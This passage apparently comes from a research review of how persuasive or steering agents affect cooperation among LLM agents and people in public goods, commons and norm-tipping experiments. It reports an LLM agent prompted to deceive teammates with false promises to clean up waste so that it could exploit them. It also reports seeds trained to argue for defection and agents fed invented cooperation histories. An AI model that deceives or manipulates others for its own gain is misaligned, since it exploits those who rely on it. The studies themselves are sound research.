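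The third row does not fit their conclusion. Assuming the four cooperative models always gave, Qwen gave in only 27.5% of rounds there, compared with 97.5% when it played with four Claudes. With four other Qwens that could talk, it gave in 62% of rounds. A single defector can therefore behave differently depending on which cooperators surround it. The four Claudes may have been more persuasive or more consistent than the four different models, but two games are too few to determine which.

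An elected manager raised cooperation to at least 99% in all six mixtures of five different models. The manager saw each member's contribution and could spend tokens to punish or reward members. In another test, a manager model from one company oversaw four worker models from another. At least 91% of contributions were above zero in every pairing, and the managers never punished or rewarded anyone. As with people, the possibility of punishment may be enough to sustain cooperation. However, cooperation reached only 56% to 76% when Qwen was both manager and workers, so it also matters which model is the manager.

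### A seed agent trained to persuade

The Claudes in these groups were not trained to influence anyone, but in *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do so, which they called a seed. In their main game, two teams of five play ten rounds. The members of each team speak in turn, then decide by majority vote whether the team will cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for more.

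To create the seed, Hsing and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated and argued for cooperation on principle, whatever the other team had done. The seed is thus close to an unconditional cooperator that has also learned to argue for cooperation.

One seed among four unmodified teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. Part of this increase may come from the seed's own vote, which should not count as steering. If unmodified members voted independently, a team rate of 24.8% would mean that each voted to cooperate about 36% of the time. By our calculation, one certain vote for cooperation would then raise the team rate to 45% even if the other members voted as before. Members who have heard the same discussion probably vote alike, which would make a single vote less likely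 to change the outcome.

Hsing and colleagues tested the role of persuasion by letting seeds announce their votes but not argue for them. With one muted seed, cooperation reached only 38%. They conclude that persuasion drives the effect, but the result for teams with three or four muted seeds makes this less certain. Those seeds had a majority and could have made their team cooperate in every round, yet the reported cooperation rate was 50%. Either muting changed how the seeds voted, or the figure also includes an opposing team that never cooperated.

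Larger teams provide better evidence for persuasion, because one member's contribution has less influence on the average, while an argument that everyone hears does not become weaker. In teams of fifteen, a single seed raised cooperation from 52% to 100% in one scenario and from 60% to 98% in another. In teams of five, the increases in the same two scenarios were 4 and 42 percentage points. Each figure comes from five runs, and results for the small teams varied widely.

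Hsing and colleagues also ran a public goods game without voting, in which they measured only what the unmodified agents gave. We calculated the total in the last column, assuming groups of five.

| Seeds | Each unmodified agent gave | Total gain across unmodified agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 | – |
| 1 | 65.8 | 29 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 33 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 15 |

The first seed made the largest difference to what each agent gave. The averaging model predicts this because each further seed adds less to the average and replaces someone who would have responded. If the figures are percentages of the endowment, the first seed could have given at most 41.5 points more than an ordinary member, so its marginal effect was at least 0.7.

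Once teams had reached stable, high cooperation, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents.

| Seeds removed | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 82.5% |

Even the lowest rate after removal is well above the 24.8% rate among teams that never had a seed. But the test began only after a team was cooperating, so it left out teams where the seed had failed to produce cooperation. The agents also still saw the previous round's outcome. Cooperation lasted best when the game was about a pandemic or AI safety and fell most in an abstract version, perhaps because the stories gave the remaining agents reasons to repeat.

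### Seeds that defect and agents that meet in pairs

A single seed trained on arguments for defection cut cooperation among LLaMA-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%. Its own vote cannot explain the drop, since under the same assumption of independent voting it would have reduced the rate only to about 42%. In similar LLaMA teams, a cooperative seed raised cooperation from 62.7% to 97%. Hsing and colleagues tested the two kinds of seed separately, so their results do not show which would prevail if both spoke to the same teammates, as would happen when a steering agent joins a group with a persuasive free rider.

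Seeds had much less influence when agents met in pairs. In a simulated world where 100 agents trade two kinds of food to survive, Hsing and colleagues trained 20%, 40% or 50% of the agents to be altruists. Without altruists, trades between two ordinary agents succeeded 34.8% of the time. The rate was no higher with 20% or 40% altruists, and rose only to 38.2% with 50%.

The effect was larger late in the simulation. Ordinary agents completed 17.9% of their trades with one another when there were no altruists, 9.7% when 20% of agents were altruists and 55.3% when half were. Many agents may have starved by then, so these rates may partly reflect who survived. Still, the contrast with the voting game resembles Suri and Watts's finding that, among people, a steady giver influenced direct neighbours but apparently nobody further away.

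### Talk as cover for a free rider

A free rider can benefit from communication without arguing for defection. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had four copies of Gemma-3-12B share a supply of apples for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste, and cleaning earned it nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed an average of two cleaners a round to keep the supply from shrinking.

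One test used three agents prompted to be benevolent and a fourth prompted to deceive the others for its own benefit. The table shows average earnings per round.

| | No messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

When agents could talk, the deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. In the groups with benevolent or neutral residents, the three honest agents each cleaned in about 62% of rounds on average without messages, or 1.9 cleaners a round. With messages, they cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds, or 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners, which was just enough to maintain the supply. The group produced more with messages, but the deceiver took all of the gain, and the honest agents earned less than they had without messages.

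The deceiver got the other players to give more, which counts as success by the measure used so far for steering agents. Showing that an agent helps its group therefore also requires looking at its own contributions and everyone's earnings.

The same deceptive prompt worked badly in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the partner could retaliate. In the apple game, honest agents could punish the deceiver only by letting waste build up for all four agents. The benevolent agents' prompts also told them not to take advantage of others, which may have made them unusually easy to exploit. But three neutral agents, told only to maximize their own payoff, did no better. Their deceptive partner earned 7.87 with messages and 3.92 without.

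### Changing a disposition through the prompt

Operators can also change the agents' types directly through the prompt. In the collective-risk game with the target of 120 units, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite gave 18 to 20 units even when there was no risk and giving could not help anyone. When the prompt added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, they gave about 1 unit or less, while Grok still gave almost everything.

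A reminder can instead make a model respond more to how its partners behave. Jung and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score. The difference between its cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones then rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The same sentence had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. For some models, a planner could therefore use a reminder to make free riders steerable before anyone sets an example.

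The amount of history in the prompt also affects cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. In a three-player public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 43.5% of the time when shown the last two rounds and 5.2% when shown the last 80. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in both cases. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

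Liu and colleagues then mixed copies that differed only in memory. Replacing agents that saw the past 2 rounds with agents that saw the past 80 lowered the group's earnings. In groups of GPT-OSS-20B with one short-memory agent and two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent cooperated 33 percentage points more often than the long-memory agents. A planner that mistook the long-memory agents for free riders might exclude them when shortening their history would have been enough.

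In a two-player trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, although the prompt stayed the same length, so old defections in the record had been reducing cooperation, not the length of the prompt. Inventing a history would deceive agents and leave them open to exploitation by a real free rider. Showing them only recent rounds avoids the deception.

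### Copies of one model

The dispositions of people in a randomly formed group are more or less independent, but those of copies of one model are not. Suppose again that 20% of available agents are free riders. Three independently chosen agents include no free riders 51% of the time and are all free riders 1% of the time. If the three are instead copies of a single randomly chosen model with the same prompt, there is an 80% chance that none is a free rider and a 20% chance that all are. The expected number of free riders is the same, but the three are never a mix, so the agent has either three possible followers or none, unless the copies later begin to behave differently.

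Copies of a model can also appear to influence one another when they only share the same tendencies. Bin Tareaf had 24 copies of a model interact in pairs to agree on a name from a list of ten. When every copy saw the names in the same order, the group agreed quickly because the copies already tended to choose the same names. When each copy saw a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Experiments on steering need a similar control, such as groups without the steering agent, to separate the agent's influence from what the copies would have done anyway.

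Shared habits are especially harmful when a group has no margin for error. In the game with a target of 120 units, copies of Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six gave about 108 in total and almost always missed the target, although one more round at 2 units each would have reached it. When a single Qwen joined five copies of Gemini Flash-Lite, which gave exactly their fair share of 20 each, its usual 18 units brought the total to 118, and the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

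Five Qwens that give 18 units each contribute 90 in total, so the group reaches the target of 120 if a sixth player gives at least 30. Grok often gave that much, and groups of five Qwens and one Grok reached the target in most games. The same contribution would have been wasted in a group of Geminis that already reached the target by themselves.

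## Norm change and collective action in mixed groups

Higher contributions may not last after the steering agent leaves. A social norm could sustain them, because members would then expect one another to give. But a mixed group includes free riders, who gain by ignoring the norm.

### How free riding weakens a norm

A norm in Bicchieri's sense rests on the beliefs that enough others follow it and that enough others think people should. A visible free rider directly undermines the first belief. If Dev keeps his token round after round, Ben and Carla learn that not everyone gives, but not that anyone approves of keeping the token. They may therefore stop giving even though each still believes the others think people should give.

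A steering agent's example should help most at this stage, because only the belief about what people do has to change, and contributions are direct evidence of what people do. If nobody objects to Dev for long enough, Ben may conclude that the others do not mind. Somebody would then have to express disapproval as well as set a generous example.

Beliefs about behaviour do not always fall first, though. In Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, the possibility that groupmates would consult AI lowered people's estimates of what others considered appropriate much more than their estimates of what others would give.

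### When the truth discourages people

A steering agent could try to correct people's beliefs about how many others contribute by announcing the actual number. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt, 2021) shows why this can backfire. People who had underestimated the number start contributing, but those who were contributing only because they had overestimated it stop.

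Suppose 40 of 100 residents contribute. If the agent announces this figure, 15 of them will stop and eight other residents will start, leaving 40 − 15 + 8 = 33 contributors. If the agent then announces the new figure, any remaining contributors who take part only when at least 35 residents do will stop too.

Free riders lower the true level of cooperation, which makes people more likely to be disappointed when they learn it. But Berger and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to underestimate how much others do for the environment. If so, learning the true level would encourage them. They also describe a field study in which cafeterias displayed the share of coffee sold in reusable mugs. The display increased mug use at a cafeteria where many customers already used them and reduced it at one where few did.

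### A minority that changes a convention

The best-known experiment on tipping points studied a convention, a shared habit that people follow because it helps them coordinate. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, randomly paired members each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name.

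The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one but succeeded in the other, which had a single extra confederate.

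A minority this small can change the norm because people remember only some of their encounters. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of about 12 encounters fitted their participants' behaviour well. By our calculation, if a quarter of the population uses the new name, about 1.4% of people will have met it in most of their last 12 encounters, and another 4% in exactly half. Some of these people switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. With a minority of 20%, only 0.4% will have met it in most of their last 12, and the process stalls.

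Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their experiment compared five groups with five others and tested no minority between 21% and 25%. It also tested only part of what a norm involves, because people can want to match a partner's name without thinking that anyone ought to use it.

### Why people keep norms they no longer want

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied societies that had a growing reason to change. The 2020 working paper describes 1,020 participants in 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. Members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue. Members' preferences then switched at random times until everyone would earn more from green. If two people chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger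 for the person whose colour was rarer in the society, so the first people to switch paid the most.

If b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty, a person who prefers green gains from choosing it once the share of others who do so reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × (b ÷ p)

This is the tipping threshold. Some people will switch earlier because they expect their own example to speed up the change. If they expect to bring it forward by γ rounds, their personal threshold is

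0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × (b ÷ p)

Someone whose threshold is zero or less is willing to go first. In the model, γ follows a bell curve, with an average and a standard deviation of 1 in the main case. From this we can calculate how many people in a society of 20 would go first once everyone prefers green.

| Tipping threshold | b ÷ p | People willing to go first | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
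| 23% | 0.54 | 11 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6 | Yes |
| 35% | 0.30 | 2 | Borderline |
| 43% | 0.14 | 0 | No |

In 96% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether a society would abandon blue. People who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. A steering agent that ignores the penalty could go first when nobody else does, but one agent would be far from enough at a threshold of 43%.

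In one condition, members set the penalties themselves and could have made change easy by keeping them low. Andreoni and colleagues report that members set them too high, which kept harmful norms in place. Punishment could therefore protect a norm of giving nothing as well as a norm of giving, if members penalize anyone who departs from the norm.

Helping people understand that they would all benefit from change was more effective. Some societies polled members on which colour they preferred, and others received information about preferences in earlier societies. Andreoni and colleagues report that such interventions helped most societies abandon the harmful norm. An agent that organizes a poll changes what people expect without switching first. In a public goods game, however, a poll would also reveal that some members prefer to free ride.

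### Why giving is harder to tip than a convention

Once everyone uses the same name for a face, anyone who uses another name loses money, so everyone has a reason to follow the convention. The public goods game lacks this incentive, because a person earns more by not contributing even when everyone else does, and free riders have more to exploit when cooperation succeeds.

Berger and colleagues show that costly giving can still have a tipping point if people dislike unequal outcomes. They use Fehr and Schmidt's fairness model, where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Take two players with one token each and a multiplier of 1.6, so that giving costs 0.2 after the giver's own return. By our calculation, such a person prefers to give if the probability that the other player gives is above

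(0.2 + α) ÷ (α + β)

If α and β are both 0.6, the threshold is two thirds. Because α is never smaller than β in this model, the threshold is always above one half. In the colour experiment, it is always below one half for people who prefer the new colour, because the change benefits them.

The next table shows a new calculation of how this difference affects a large mixed population. A committed minority always follows the new behaviour, some people never do, and the rest decide from their memory of 12 random encounters. They adopt a convention if more than half of the people they remember followed it, and they give if more than two thirds gave. At exactly half or two thirds, they choose at random.

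| People who never follow | Minority needed to tip a convention | Minority needed to tip giving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 43% |
| 10% | 25% | 45% |
| 20% | 27% | No tipping point |

People who refuse to change do little to protect an old convention. But if 20% of people are free riders, giving no longer has a tipping point, and a committed minority of 43% would persuade only about 8% of the conditional cooperators. Without free riders, the same minority would eventually persuade all of them.

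Free riders also matter after a committed minority has succeeded in spreading a new behaviour. If the minority then begins to behave like everyone else while 20% of people still refuse, a convention would survive but giving would collapse. People are also less likely to refuse a convention, because refusing costs them money.

The tipping point for cooperation depends on how demanding the behavior is as well as on who is in the group. In three illustrative examples, Berger and colleagues assume a tipping point of 10% of the population for switching off the lights in a public bathroom, 50% for taking bottles to a recycling station and 90% for avoiding flights. They also point out that the tipping point can disappear when many people never cooperate. Making cooperation less demanding could restore the tipping point. Payments are one way to do this, but they may weaken people's own motivation,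 and cooperation may fall again when the payments stop.

Neither tipping experiment included people who profited from not changing when everyone else had. The success of a planted minority in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a steering agent could establish a norm of giving among free riders.

### Player types in a shared fishery

In a common-pool game, people cooperate by taking less from a resource that can run out. In *Playing nice in the sandbox* (van Klingeren, 2020), groups of four players fished from a shared stock for 40 rounds. Each player usually received 50 units a round and chose how many to spend on fishing. With a full stock, each unit spent returned 4, but the return fell as the stock shrank. Players were told in the instructions that the stock could recover fully if each of them spent no more than 30 units.

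In a study of 344 people in Britain and the Netherlands, some groups had unequal incomes, with two players receiving 40 units and two receiving 60. Others mixed people with two identities, based on which of two painters they preferred. A third set combined both differences, so everyone with one identity was richer than everyone with the other. Unequal incomes alone increased cooperation, but the combination eventually reduced it.

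A repeat with 144 people in India used a real identity, whether players came from Mumbai or Bangalore. Van Klingeren (2022), in *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity*, reports that groups with both economic and sociocultural differences had the best results this time. One possible reason is that British and Dutch players in such groups felt less fairly treated than those in groups without differences, while Indian players did not.

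The 2022 paper also sorted players by their usual fishing effort and by how their effort varied with what the others did in the previous round.

| Type | Britain and the Netherlands | India |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 31% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 26% | 35% |
| Free riders | 23% | 35% |

The British and Dutch groups with combined differences had the most free riders, 33%. The equivalent Indian groups had the most unconditional cooperators and only 16% conditional cooperators. Van Klingeren suggests that unconditional cooperators kept the stock up because they did not copy the free riders.

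A new calculation with the averaging model illustrates this. Suppose a steering agent spends 30 units on fishing and a free rider spends 50. If the other two members are unconditional cooperators who spend 30 each, the group spends 140. If they instead match the others' average exactly, they spend 40 each and the group spends 160. A full stock can sustain only 120. The agent could bring either group down to 120 by cutting its own spending to 10. The matchers would respond by spending less, which would provide half of the 40-unit reduction their group needs. Unconditional cooperators would not respond, so the agent would have to offset the free rider alone, but their group needs a reduction of only 20 units.

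The types may also be a result of the groups' success rather than its cause. A conditional cooperator whose groupmates all spend about 30 units will do the same and look like an unconditional cooperator. This possibility matters especially for the Indian groups with combined differences, because there were only nine of them.

Van Klingeren then simulated groups with the measured shares of each type. In seven of eight conditions, these simulations matched the experiments better than simulations of groups with a single type. The exception was the combined condition in India, where simulated groups of only unconditional cooperators matched better. Because the shares came from the same experiments, the simulations do not independently test whether group composition caused the results. The experiments also did not include a steering agent.

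### Conditional cooperators and forest patrols

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups of people who use and manage forests in Ethiopia. They measured the share of conditional cooperators in each group with an experiment and the effort members put into monitoring with a survey, and used separate data on the forest's condition. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully.

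Rustagi and colleagues identify monitoring as a key way conditional cooperators enforce cooperation. The averaging model assumes that conditional cooperators only respond to what others do, but those who patrol also make it harder for free riders to take wood unnoticed. Replacing a free rider with a conditional cooperator may therefore help a group more than the model predicts.

Patrols also let honest users see whether others are keeping the rules, and they show that some members care enough to spend time enforcing them. A steering agent that joins a patrol could therefore support both of the beliefs that sustain a norm. This is a plausible reading of the forest evidence, but the study did not test it by adding anyone to a group.

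The comparison alone cannot show that conditional cooperators improve forests. Living in a group that manages its forest well may teach people to expect cooperation, and so turn some of them into conditional cooperators. Groups could also differ in ways that affect both their forests and their members' attitudes. Even if conditional cooperators do improve forests, the result concerns their share of the group, not the effect of one person who sets an example.

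A later study of forest management, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, tried to account for groups not forming at random and possibly differing from the start. It found the best forests where groups had both formal rules on forest use and values that favoured cooperation, while groups with only one of the two did less well. A planner who introduces rules may therefore achieve little in a group with few conditional cooperators, and a steering agent may achieve little in a cooperative group without rules.

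### How leaders punish

How well rules work also depends on who enforces them. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) had the actual leaders of Ethiopian forest groups watch members play a cooperation game and let them punish players. The leaders all faced the same situation but punished in very different ways. Groups whose leaders emphasized equality and efficiency had better forests, while those whose leaders punished indiscriminately had relatively poor ones.

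The first section's game shows why indiscriminate punishment fails. Dev gains 0.6 by keeping his token. If a leader fines only him 0.8 for keeping it, he does better by giving it. If the leader fines everyone 0.8, Dev still gains 0.6 by keeping his token, and Ana pays a fine even though she gave hers.

Partial mistakes also do harm. Suppose a leader fines 90% of the people who keep their tokens but also 40% of those who give. Giving then reduces the chance of a fine by only 50 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 tokens to make giving worthwhile. With a fine of that size, people who give lose an average of 0.48 tokens to undeserved fines. They may also conclude that the leader does not care whether they follow the norm.

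The link between leaders and forests is again a correlation. The leaders were already in place, so Kosfeld and Rustagi could not assign them to groups at random. A group with many conditional cooperators may have been more likely to end up with a fair leader, and routine rule-breaking in a group may have made its leader harsher.
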